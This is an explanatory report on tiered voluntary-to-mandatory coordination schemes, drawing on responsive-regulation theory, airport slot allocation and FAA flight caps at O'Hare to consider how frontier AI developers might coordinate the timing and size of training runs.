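# Tiered voluntary-to-mandatory schemes for coordinating frontier AI training runs

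## What a tiered scheme is and what it would coordinate in AI training

A tiered scheme limits what a group of competitors do through successive levels of obligation, from voluntary adjustment to binding limits, with a rule or practice for moving between them. Airports have allocated scarce landing times this way for decades. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar schemes for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

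Suppose a town square has room for eight food trucks at lunchtime, and twelve turn up. In the facilitation tier, a neutral party, such as the clerk of the traders' association, looks at everyone's plans and proposes that some trucks come on other days. Any owner may refuse. If too many refuse, the scheme moves to the coordination tier, where the clerk assigns the days under rules that the owners have agreed to. In the binding tier, the town council issues eight permits a day and fines anyone who trades without one.

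An owner who keeps coming every day while others stay away sells more lunches than before and is a free rider, someone who gains from others' restraint without showing any. A trader from the next town who never joined the association can free-ride too. The owners also know that the council may step in, and that its permits may suit them less than the clerk's suggestions. This prospect, the background threat, can persuade owners to cooperate while nobody can compel them.

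A working scheme needs to limit something outsiders can count, such as the trucks on the square. It also needs a trigger, an event or measurement that moves the scheme from one tier to the next, such as the road being blocked on three days in one month. Without a trigger, the owners can argue indefinitely about whether the voluntary tier has failed. Finally, the scheme needs an allocator to decide who gets which days, and a penalty for anyone who ignores the decision.

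### The enforcement pyramid

The general theory of escalating from persuasion to compulsion comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). At the time, most regulators believed businesses comply when officials reason with them, while most scholars of regulation believed only punishment works. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, and had found evidence for both views. Profit-making nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. But when money was their main motive, firms exploited regulators who only used persuasion.

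Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm does not comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then temporarily suspends the firm's licence or shuts the plant, and finally revokes the licence. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses that step, and most cases end at the base. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator steps back down. Game theorists call this rule tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating against cheating, and forgiving once the cheating stops.

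The middle steps make a regulator's threats credible. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would find the sanction out of proportion to most offences. The station's managers know this and can ignore the threat. The middle steps also remove the reward for stalling. A firm that expects to negotiate benefits from holding out, because it postpones its costs and may win concessions. It loses that benefit if continued refusal brings heavier sanctions.

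A second pyramid, for whole industries, comes closer to a tiered scheme. At the base, an industry regulates itself. One step up, each firm writes its own rules, and the state ratifies them and enforces them if the firm does not. Above that, the state issues commands, with discretionary punishment at first and mandatory punishment at the top. Because escalation would burden well-behaved firms too, an industry association has a reason to discipline members who free-ride. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that a regulator visibly able to escalate to the top will seldom have to. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite adds that regulation also needs third parties, since a regulator left alone with an industry is open to capture by money.

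The evidence for the book's conclusion is suggestive. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting production on oil rigs, but never or hardly ever used them. This finding does not establish that the unused powers made firms comply, and regulators elsewhere have found gradual escalation hard to carry out. Even so, *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article on how citizens react to enforcement, describes the idea as arguably the most influential recent model in the field.

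The pyramid lacks an allocator, which a tiered scheme needs to divide a limited quantity among competitors. Ayres and Braithwaite begin with a rule that each firm either keeps or breaks, and with an agency that already has its powers.

### Frontier training runs

A frontier training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models of its time. Thousands of specialised chips work in parallel for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit a very large dataset. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

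The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. These estimates are uncertain because they depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

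The length of a run depends on how many chips the developer uses. The Grok 4 computation would occupy 100,000 H100s for a little over 100 days, or 200,000 for about 50. For one large OpenAI run, Epoch AI used ranges of 90 to 165 days and 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

Few companies can do this. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counted on regulators having to watch only five to ten companies worldwide, and saw this concentration as an advantage for governance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and estimates the computing capacity each was using at the end of 2025, converted into equivalent numbers of H100 chips:

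| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Spending has risen with capacity. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

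Belfield also wrote that a frontier run takes up a large fraction of a company's computing power for months, but this may no longer be true. On the figures above, all of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have trained Grok 4 in about six days. The runs of 2026 are probably much larger, since training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

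The gap in the figures exists because companies keep training details secret. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration, parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Estimates for older closed models are also rough. Epoch AI inferred the computation used to train Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores and labelled the result low-precision. An allocator would therefore need access to the companies' own records to limit the size of training runs.

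### Why a developer may not slow down alone

The leading developers are close together. In March 2026, Anthropic ranked first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481 on Arena, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one (Stanford HAI, 2026). A 22-point lead means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. A developer that waits a few months while the others continue could easily drop out of the leading group, and may lose customers and investors as a result.

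Each developer would rather see everyone slow down than everyone race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do, so all of them race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. The same reasoning applies between countries, since American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The developers' preferences may not have this form, but if they do, good intentions are not enough to make them slow down.

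Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes preparedness for AI failures as a public good. Its benefits spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever slows development or narrows the use of a model. He therefore expects free riding, as well as holdouts, meaning firms that resist a limit unless it applies consistently to their competitors.

Companies and their staff say much the same. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, and a day later Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies later asked the US government to back international work on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress without a full stop. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI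 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow progress alone. Such statements also suit employers by giving them a reason not to slow down on their own.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (post quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every developer (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). A developer can evidently slow down alone by some weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 or more gives a rough idea of how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the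 same.

### What a scheme could coordinate

The simplest thing to coordinate is the start date of a training run. Developers could notify a neutral party of their planned dates, and that party could propose delays or a sequence. A date is easy to state and fairly easy to check from inside a company. But delaying a run may also make it larger. If its size keeps to the trend of fivefold growth a year, a run that starts six weeks late will be about 20 percent larger.

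A limit on the size of training runs deals with that directly. Belfield explains that regulators have tended to measure size by computation because developers can calculate it before a run, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after training it. But a cap on the largest runs would miss progress that comes from better methods. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5 without such a jump in scale.

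It would also miss experiments. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of the research portion went to experiments rather than final training runs. A scheme could instead limit the share of computing power that each developer spends on making models more capable. This would cover far more of the relevant work, but the accounting would be harder, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments, and some experiments improve both safety and capability. Applying the same percentage to every developer would also preserve existing differences in computing power. With the fleets of late 2025, a limit of one quarter would leave OpenAI about 436,000 chip equivalents for capability work and SpaceXAI about 154,000.

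Finally, developers could agree on the conditions for resuming after a failed test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety policies with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Mengesha objects that these thresholds are internal, so no company knows how the others would respond to the same warning. Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. A shared condition would have to be precise. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate still stopped contributing to a common fund when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

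### Escalation by design and replacement by law

In a scheme designed to escalate, the participants know from the beginning which trigger ends the voluntary tier, who will then allocate, and roughly what they will lose, so they can weigh refusing now against a known consequence. People often use the same words for a voluntary pledge that a legislature later replaces with a law, and the two may look alike in hindsight because voluntary restraint came before compulsion in both. But while such a pledge is in force, nobody knows whether a law will come or what it will contain, and companies can spend their effort lobbying against it.

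American workplace safety regulation in the 1980s resembles the second arrangement. The federal safety agency experimented with self-regulation between 1982 and 1984 but never expanded the experiments into full programmes. It imposed no penalties above $100,000 in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. Ayres and Braithwaite present the change as part of a general flux in regulation and mention no trigger that firms could have foreseen.

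Belfield's plan for AI is harder to classify. It would at first require developers to notify the government of a planned frontier run, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to obtain approval before starting. He lays out the steps in advance, but the first is already compulsory, and moving from one to the next depends on a general judgement that risks have risen.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is so far an ordinary pledge, with no trigger that would turn it into the longer legal wait Amodei proposes. In the United States, the threat behind such pledges is that Congress may legislate. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It adds that the shape of any legislation is still unclear. Londono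 (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. With at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, the Democrats would need Republican votes in both chambers to reach the two-thirds majorities that override a veto.

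## Airport slots: three levels and how an airport moves between them

More than 3,000 airports worldwide offer commercial flights. At roughly 200 of them, an airline may not land or take off without an airport slot, which is permission to use the airport's facilities at a specific date and time. At a second group, a neutral official suggests changes to the airlines' schedules, and the airlines may refuse. At the rest, airlines only give notice of their planned flights.

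These arrangements follow the *Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines* (2020), a rulebook that three industry associations publish together: Airports Council International (ACI), representing airports; the International Air Transport Association (IATA), representing airlines; and the Worldwide Airport Coordinators Group (WWACG), representing the organisations that allocate slots. IATA's *The Evolution of the Slot Guidelines* (2023) traces the rulebook to scheduling guidelines from 2000, which replaced a procedures guide from the 1990s. Airports gained an equal say with airlines and coordinators only in the reforms of 2019 and 2020. A board with equal seats for each group must now agree to every change.

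### The three levels

| Level | Congestion | Who manages the schedule | What an airline must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacity is generally adequate at all times | Nobody | Give notice of its plans |
| 2 | Congestion is possible in some periods, and agreed changes can resolve it | A facilitator | Submit its plans and consider proposed changes, which it may refuse |
| 3 | Demand significantly exceeds capacity, and voluntary changes have failed | A coordinator | Hold a slot for every landing and take-off |

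Level 2 is a facilitation tier, in which a facilitator suggests other times to airlines. Level 3 combines the coordination and binding tiers. A common allocator divides the capacity under agreed rules, and an airline without a slot cannot use the airport, with exceptions such as humanitarian flights. The industry calls Level 3 airports "coordinated", which can mislead readers into thinking that airlines are still working things out among themselves, when participation is compulsory.

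The compulsion comes from national or EU law. The guidelines are an industry document, and a state's own regulations override them. The EU law is Regulation 95/93, from 1993. *A Review of Certain Aspects of the Slot Allocation Process* (2020), which MIT aeronautics professor Odoni wrote for ACI's European branch, counted 32 states that apply it, including Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. According to IATA's *WSG Strategic Review* (2019), coordinators can themselves penalize repeated and deliberate misuse by giving an airline lower priority next season or withdrawing its slots, but financial sanctions depend on the applicable law.

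Regulations override the associations' guidelines where the two differ, as a change to the rules on series shows. Coordinators allocate most slots in series, which are slots at about the same time on the same weekday throughout a season. A series must contain at least five slots, but the guidelines raise the minimum to seven for summer seasons from summer 2027. Airport Coordination Limited (ACL), which allocates slots in several countries, wrote in *Series of Slots Increasing from 5 to 7 Slots* (2026) that it would apply the new minimum in Saudi Arabia, New Zealand and Australia. It has to keep to five in Britain and the EU because regulations there still define a series as five slots.

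The Dutch coordinator, ACNL, went further in 2020. It received the new guidelines three days before they took effect, when it was already allocating slots for the coming winter, and decided to set them aside until further notice, according to its *Worldwide Airport Slot Guidelines (WASG)*. Airline associations want to end such differences and are asking governments to let their laws follow each revision of the guidelines, according to International Airport Review's *Airline associations unite to call for global alignment of slot regulations*.

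### Who sets the limit and who divides it

Level 2 and Level 3 both start from a declared capacity, the number of movements (landings or take-offs) or passengers that an airport says it can handle in a given period. The airport's management, or another competent body, sets the figure after studying the runways, parking areas, terminals, airspace and environmental restrictions. It consults the airlines and reviews the figure before each summer and winter season.

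The coordinator takes the declared capacity as given and divides it among the airlines. ACI, IATA and WWACG require coordinators to be functionally and financially independent of any single interested party, and to treat all airlines alike. A committee of airlines, the airport and air traffic controllers advises the coordinator and mediates complaints, but the coordinator makes the allocation. Separating the job of setting capacity from the job of allocating it limits the damage a biased party can do. An airport that wants fewer flights can declare a lower capacity but cannot choose which airline loses out, and a coordinator who favours one airline cannot create extra capacity for it.

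Coordinators and airlines settle many of the details at a conference that IATA holds twice a year, in June for the following winter and in November for the following summer. Delegates may discuss slots and schedule changes, but the guidelines forbid discussion of prices, market entry or other competitively sensitive matters.

The declared capacity is often the weakest part of the system. IATA, the airlines' association, complains in its *Worldwide Airport Slots Fact Sheet* (2025) that some airports have not reviewed their figure in a decade, and that others declare a capacity without assessing whether they can deliver it. IATA is not neutral, since its members would benefit from higher figures. But the complaint matters because even a perfectly fair coordinator can only allocate the capacity the airport declares.

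Lowering the limit is harder than raising it. An airline that used a series of slots one summer has a historic right to keep them the next summer, and the same applies from winter to winter. Under the guidelines, an airport that reduces its capacity must still honour these rights. An airport whose slots all carry historic rights therefore has little room to cut flights unless airlines give up slots or a government overrides the guidelines.

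### How a facilitator persuades airlines at Level 2

Airlines send the facilitator their planned flights before the season. If the total for some period exceeds the declared capacity, the facilitator proposes changes and explains why. ACI, IATA and WWACG ask facilitators to move as few flights as possible, by as little time as possible.

Flights that operated in the previous equivalent season have priority over new ones. The facilitator also favours flights that will run for more of the season, regular flights over occasional ones, and flights whose times can't change much because the other airport has a curfew. An airline that dislikes its new time can accept it for now and ask the facilitator to keep its preferred time on a waiting list.

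An airline may also refuse outright, and the facilitator has no power to stop the flight. The main deterrent is that the airport may move to Level 3, where every airline needs a slot. Airports use this prospect openly, with ACI calling airline cooperation at Level 2 "essential to prevent escalation to Level 3". It has the weakness of any collective punishment, because an airline that refuses gets its preferred time immediately, while all the airlines share the consequences of a change of level.

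Under the guidelines, the facilitator therefore records each case where an airline's refusal to move a flight takes the airport over its declared capacity. If the airport later moves to Level 3, the airline should not receive historic rights for those flights.

Without this rule, an airline could gain by refusing to move its flights. When an airport first reaches Level 3, the coordinator bases historic rights on the flights that airlines planned and operated in the previous equivalent season. An airline that saw the change coming could add flights at the busiest time, refuse to move them, and hold a lasting claim to that time a year later. The record of refusals removes that gain, but it doesn't cover flights added early, before the airport is full and the facilitator has any reason to object. Baselines for AI computing power could invite the same behaviour.

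### Moving up to Level 3

The change from Level 2 to Level 3 involves six steps:

1. The airport's management requests the change, or airlines with at least half of the airport's traffic do so. The responsible authority can also act on its own initiative.
2. The airport, or another competent body, analyses demand and capacity. IATA (2020) expects this analysis to look for ways of removing the bottleneck through construction or different operating methods, and to estimate how long each would take and what it would cost.
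3. The authority considers three conditions. Demand may significantly exceed capacity, the airport cannot expand quickly enough, and voluntary schedule changes have failed or do not work.
4. The authority consults everyone affected and takes their views into account.
5. If it decides to go ahead, it notifies the airlines and IATA by 1 April for the following winter or by 1 September for the following summer.
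6. The authority appoints a coordinator, who compares the facilitator's records with the flights that airlines actually operated, and determines the first historic rights.

The failure of voluntary changes triggers the move to Level 3, but the three conditions do not specify how many refusals count as failure or how far demand must exceed capacity. ACI, IATA and WWACG call for "quantitative and transparent criteria" in the analysis but let each airport or authority choose them. Airlines at Level 2 therefore know roughly what will happen if cooperation fails, but they cannot calculate when. The guidelines also allow an airport to go straight from Level 1 to Level 3 through the same process. This is hard to reconcile with the third condition, because a Level 1 airport has no facilitator whose attempts to arrange voluntary changes could have failed.

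An airline that refuses to move a summer flight keeps the time it wanted until Level 3 applies to that flight, which normally cannot happen before the next summer season begins at the end of March. Level 3 can apply then only if the authority completes the analysis and consultation by the preceding 1 September.

The trigger's effect also depends on whether airlines fear Level 3, and some may welcome it. If an airline has cooperated and already flies at good times, its current schedule would become a set of historic rights. It would lose the freedom to add flights at will, but so would its competitors. Since airlines with half of the traffic can request the change, a dominant airline at its main airport may be able to start the process itself, though the authority still has to find that the conditions hold.

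An authority can also impose Level 3 for a single season, for example during the Olympics or when an airport temporarily loses capacity. Airlines gain no historic rights from such a season, so they cannot use a short surge to acquire lasting claims. ACL's *Dubai International Airport* describes how airlines moved flights to the city's second airport, Dubai World Central, while Dubai International closed a runway for repairs. Dubai World Central was at Level 3 only during the closure.

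### Enhanced Level 2

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is large, and some airports have had trouble with the gap. Between 2016 and 2019, the three associations reviewed the guidelines with more than 80 specialists. One group, with members from five airlines, five airports and seven coordinating organisations, looked at busy Level 2 airports where airlines did not comply with voluntary requests. It proposed an "Enhanced Level 2" with stronger rules and sanctions, which would still leave airlines more flexibility than Level 3 does.

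The group tested the idea in a simulation of a full season at five European airports, using data from airlines and coordinators. According to IATA's summary, the coordinator could fit more of the demand into peak hours and the airports would run more efficiently. The group recommended a live trial to get quantitative data.

A simulation can show whether stricter management would produce a better schedule, but not whether airlines would accept the stricter rules. Airlines' refusals to cooperate were the reason for the proposal. In 2023, IATA still listed Enhanced Level 2 under trials and simulations and gave no results of a live trial. The proposal is still useful evidence about Level 2, because specialists from all three sides of the industry agreed that the prospect of Level 3 had not been enough to secure cooperation at some busy airports. The summary does not give the number of airports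 or refusals.

### One busy hour at Level 2 and Level 3

A hypothetical airport has a declared capacity of 40 movements an hour. Airlines request 46 for the hour from 08:00 on Mondays next summer. They operated 30 of these flights last summer, and the other 16 are new.

At Level 2, the 30 existing flights have priority. The facilitator asks the airlines to move six of the 16 new flights to 07:40 or 09:10, when the airport has room. Suppose the airlines agree for four flights and refuse for two. The hour then has 42 movements, two more than the airport can handle, and aircraft queue. The airlines that refused are free riders, since their flights leave when they wanted and others made room for them. The facilitator records the two refusals.

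If the airport had already been at Level 3, the coordinator would first have confirmed the 30 flights with historic rights and then put the remaining ten slots in a pool. Half of the pool has to go to new entrants if enough of them apply, and the other half to everyone else. Since 2019, the guidelines have defined new entrants as airlines with fewer than seven slots at the airport on that day, up from fewer than five. The reviewers also considered thresholds of nine and 20, but IATA explains that so many airlines would have qualified that the priority would soon have meant little.

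Suppose new entrants made nine of the 16 new requests and other airlines made seven. Each group receives five slots. Four requests from new entrants and two from other airlines fail, and the coordinator offers those airlines different times or puts them on a waiting list. If new entrants had made only three requests, all three would have succeeded, and the other airlines would have received the remaining seven slots. In practice, the coordinator balances the pool over the whole day, and if necessary over several seasons, so the split need not be even in every hour.

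The coordinator still has to choose five of the nine new entrants' requests. ACI, IATA and WWACG rule out simply dividing slots in proportion. They list considerations in no particular order, including how much of the season each flight would cover, how long the airline has been waiting, competition on the route, connections for passengers, and the environment. This leaves the coordinator a good deal of discretion, which is one reason the coordinator's independence matters. A new entrant that turns down a slot within an hour of its requested time loses its new-entrant status for that season.

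If the authority instead moves the airport to Level 3 after the Level 2 season, historic rights are based on that season, when airlines operated 42 flights in the hour. The two flights they had refused to move earn no rights, but the other 40 do, provided the airlines operated them regularly. Those 40 fill the declared capacity, leaving no slots in the pool for new entrants. Basing rights on the summer before the Level 2 season would have left ten. The choice of baseline year can therefore matter more to newcomers than the share of the pool reserved for them.

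### The 80% rule

An airline that operates at least 80% of the flights in a series of slots can claim the same series in the next equivalent season. Otherwise the slots go back into the pool. Coordinators apply the test to each weekday separately, so an airline with a daily 08:00 flight holds seven series and can lose one while keeping the other six.

For a series of 22 Mondays, 80% is 17.6 flights, so the airline must operate 18 and may cancel four. If it cancels a fifth, it has operated only 77% and loses its claim to all 22 slots. A series of five and the new summer minimum of seven each allow only one cancellation.

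The coordinator bases the calculation on the slots an airline holds on 31 January for the summer season, or on 31 August for the winter. An airline that no longer wants a series must return it about two weeks before that date, so that others can use it. ACI, IATA and WWACG tell coordinators to publish the names of airlines that return series late, and to give those airlines lower priority the following year if the delay was intentional. Flights cancelled because of severe weather, a closed airport or a strike count as operated.

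Governments sometimes grant wider relief. In May 2026 the British government relaxed the rule because of the conflict in the Middle East. Under ACL's guidance (ACL, 2026), airlines could choose which slots to return and did not have to give up whole series. The relief covered slots they had held in summer 2025 or had acquired from another airline before 31 January 2026, but not slots newly allocated for summer 2026. An airline that had just entered an airport through the pool therefore had to meet the usual 80% requirement, while established competitors at the same airport received relief.

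### Whether airports move back down

ACI, IATA and WWACG describe slot allocation as an interim solution until the airport can expand. The process for lowering an airport's level is similar to the process for raising it. If the airport's management, or airlines with at least half of the traffic, conclude that there is enough capacity for Level 2 or Level 1, the authority should lower the level after another full analysis and consultation. Coordinators have a duty to advise on anything that would help bring the level down, even though this would end their role at that airport.

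Odoni gives the number of Level 3 airports in five consecutive seasons:

| Season | Worldwide | Europe | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | 177 | 103 | 14 |
| Winter 2017/18 | 161 | 75 | 13 |
| Summer 2018 | 204 | 104 | 27 |
| Winter 2018/19 | 180 | 78 | 25 |
| Summer 2019 | 204 | 104 | 23 |

Some airports evidently move down, because the number of Level 3 airports in Europe fell by at least a quarter in both winters. These airports are full only in the holiday months and return to Level 3 the next summer. This seasonal pattern shows that a binding tier need not apply all year, but not that an airport can resolve its congestion.

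Lasting moves are harder to find. The worldwide number of Level 3 airports was the same in the summers of 2018 and 2019, but the Americas had four fewer in 2019 and other regions had four more. At least four airports in the Americas must have left Level 3, unless the counting method changed. Some of these designations may have been temporary from the start.

Over a longer period, more airports have entered Level 3 than have left it. IATA counted 215 Level 3 airports in summer 2025, 11 more than in summer 2019. It also reports that an average of nine airports a year newly enter Level 2 or Level 3, which would be about 54 over those six years. Many of them probably went to Level 2, and others may have replaced airports that moved down, but the totals are not detailed enough to determine how many.

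The most obvious reason is that airports are slow to build. Odoni attributes Europe's large share of Level 3 airports to physical constraints, limits on air traffic control and environmental concerns, all of which tend to last. Of the 25 busiest airports in Europe in 2018, 24 were at Level 3. Coordinated airports make up about 6% of the world's commercial airports, but IATA estimates that around 43% of all passengers depart from one.

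Established airlines may have another reason to keep an airport at Level 3. Historic rights do not exist at Level 2, so a move down would replace their firm claim to slots with a priority for last season's flights. They would lose little at an airport with plenty of spare capacity. But where the law lets airlines trade slots, as in Britain and the United States, they would also lose something they could sell. Under the guidelines, the airport or airlines with half of the traffic can request a move down, but a newcomer with a few flights cannot do so by itself.

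American policy has been to keep schedule coordination to a minimum, so although many US airports are severely congested, only New York's John F. Kennedy airport was at Level 3 in 2020. The United States has also used flight limits that are not part of the three-level system, sometimes after asking airlines for voluntary cuts.

### Protection of incumbents

Critics argue that historic rights protect the airlines that arrived first. A coordinator may confiscate historic slots only for proven, intentional misuse, not to make room for a newcomer. New entrants share half of the pool, which contains the slots that established airlines have not claimed. In the example above, they received five of the 40 slots, or one eighth of the airport's capacity in that hour. If the established airlines reclaim every slot, the pool is empty and new entrants get none.

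The criticism also comes from within the industry. Routes' *Worldwide Airport Slot Board (WASB)* reports that ACI, one of the three associations behind the guidelines, has repeatedly called for reform because current slot rules restrict consumer choice and connections.

IATA replies that the real problem is a shortage of runways and terminals, which no allocation method can fix. It points out that critics focus on a few exceptionally full airports, such as London Heathrow, Amsterdam, Hong Kong and John F. Kennedy. Low-cost airlines including easyJet, JetBlue and AirAsia have entered congested airports and grown under the existing rules. IATA adds that historic rights let airlines sell tickets almost a year ahead, because they know they will still have their slots.

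IATA is an interested party because many of its member airlines hold historic rights. IATA (2024) says it has some 340 members, which carry more than 80% of all air traffic. The low-cost airlines show that entry is possible at some congested airports, but not how many other airlines tried and failed. IATA concedes that newcomers may find no slots in the pool at the fullest airports. They then have to buy slots from an existing holder, if the law allows it.

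Economists have long proposed that airlines pay for slots directly. Odoni thinks that charging more at busy times deserves serious consideration in the longer term. IATA opposes auctions and claims that every attempt has failed, without naming any. Its better argument is that an airport or government that earned money from scarce slots might build less to keep the price high. IATA does support trading between airlines, which makes it easier for slots to reach the airline that values them most. But the payment goes to the incumbent, which often received the slots for nothing. Trading therefore makes entry easier for newcomers with money, while airlines that arrived early keep their advantage.

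### Flights operated only to keep slots

The 80% rule can also make airlines waste fuel and airport capacity on almost empty flights. An airline that has cancelled four flights in the 22-week series has a strong reason to operate the remaining 18, however few tickets it sells, because it would lose the whole series if it cancelled one more.

IATA responds that the busiest airports achieve more than 95% use of their slots, and that airlines rarely need the full 20% margin. In normal times, then, most series are well above the threshold. This answers only part of the criticism, because an empty flight operated to protect a series counts as use and raises the percentage. Counting these flights would require knowing how full the aircraft were and what the airlines would have done without the rule.

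The problem should be worst when demand falls suddenly, as governments acknowledge when they suspend or relax the rule. IATA itself accepts the mechanism when it argues that a threshold above 80% would force airlines to fly more regardless of demand.

Airlines made the same objection to longer series during the review of the guidelines, arguing that a higher minimum would make them fly in weeks when few people wanted to travel. The reviewers kept the minimum at five weeks in 2019, but the board later chose seven for summer seasons. From summer 2027, at airports that apply the new minimum, an airline that wants slots only for the six busiest weeks of the holidays can either fly a seventh week to obtain historic rights or apply again every year for whatever slots are left.

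## American airports where voluntary flight cuts came first

When delays become severe at an American airport outside Level 3, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ask airlines to cut flights and then issue a temporary order limiting flights there. It did this at Chicago O'Hare in 2004 and 2026, and at Newark in 2025.

### Voluntary cuts at O'Hare in 2004

A federal rule limited flights at O'Hare until July 2002, when Congress's phase-out of such rules took effect there. Airlines added flights and delays grew. In November 2003, only 57% of arrivals were on time, the lowest share among 31 major American airports, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2005). Airlines nevertheless published schedules with even more flights for January and February 2004.

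In January, American and United, which together operated about 88% of O'Hare's scheduled flights, agreed to cut 5% of the flights they had planned for peak hours. In *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport, Order Establishing Scheduling Limits* (2026), the FAA recalls that it accepted this offer instead of calling a meeting of all airlines, but kept the right to call one later. Delays stayed high, and the two airlines agreed to cut another 2.5%. (The 2026 order dates this second cut to a meeting in August 2004, but the FAA's account from 2005 places it before the meeting.)

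The cuts did not end the delays. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that 36.1% of arrivals and 31.7% of departures had been late so far that year. Its article *Third round of reductions this year aimed at slashing delays* reported that other airlines had added flights after American and United agreed to their cuts. American and United blamed low-cost competitors such as Independence Air, which had just started flying. Bad weather also contributed to the delays.

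Free riding alone probably does not explain the failure. If American and United also had 88% of peak-hour flights, their combined cut of 7.5% removed about 6.6% of all peak flights. The other airlines, with 12%, would have had to increase their peak flights by more than half to cancel it out. The cuts were also weak because American and United made them from planned schedules that had just grown. An airline that plans 10% more flights and then cuts 5% of them still flies more than before.

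Free riding may have done more damage to the chances of renewing the cuts. The FAA's orders recording them were due to expire on 30 October. By summer, the agency thought American and United were unlikely to extend their cuts, and it pointed out that they were the only two of O'Hare's many airlines to have made any.

### The meeting and the cap

Without an agreement, the airlines' preliminary schedules for November 2004 would have pushed arrivals at O'Hare in one hour 32% above what the airport could handle in ideal conditions. FlightGlobal put the possible peak at 132 arrivals an hour. The FAA warned that it would impose limits on its own if domestic airlines did not reduce their autumn schedules, and invited all scheduled airlines to a meeting in August.

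Sixteen airlines took part in the negotiations, according to PBS (2004). They accepted a limit of 88 arrivals an hour for most of the day, slightly more than the 86 officials had discussed earlier. The limit was 98 for the hour from 8 p.m. United gave up 20 arrivals between noon and 8 p.m., and American gave up 17. These cuts total fewer than five arrivals an hour, so the cap must also have relied on moving flights to quieter times and dropping planned additions.

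The FAA turned these offers into an order that took effect on 1 November. The order covered U.S. and Canadian airlines, and allowed limited room for new airlines to start flying to O'Hare and for airlines with few flights there to add more.

| Period | Limit on flights | Delays |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | None | 57% of arrivals on time |
| December 2003 | None | 60% of arrivals on time |
| January to summer 2004 | Voluntary cuts by two airlines | 64% of arrivals on time |
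| November 2004 | Hourly cap | Minutes of arrival delay 42% lower than in November 2003 |
| November 2004 to February 2005 | Hourly cap | Minutes of arrival delay 22% lower than with the August 2004 schedules |
| Year to October 2005 | Hourly cap | 24% fewer delays than in the previous year |

The 42% figure probably overstates the cap's effect, since November 2004 had good weather. The 22% figure also covers the winter storms that followed, and is close to the 20% that the research organisation MITRE had predicted from a simulation. The last figure, which AviationPros reported, compares two whole years and so avoids seasonal differences. American and United were making voluntary cuts for most of the earlier year, so this figure is the closest available comparison between the voluntary and binding tiers, although the weather may have differed between the two years.

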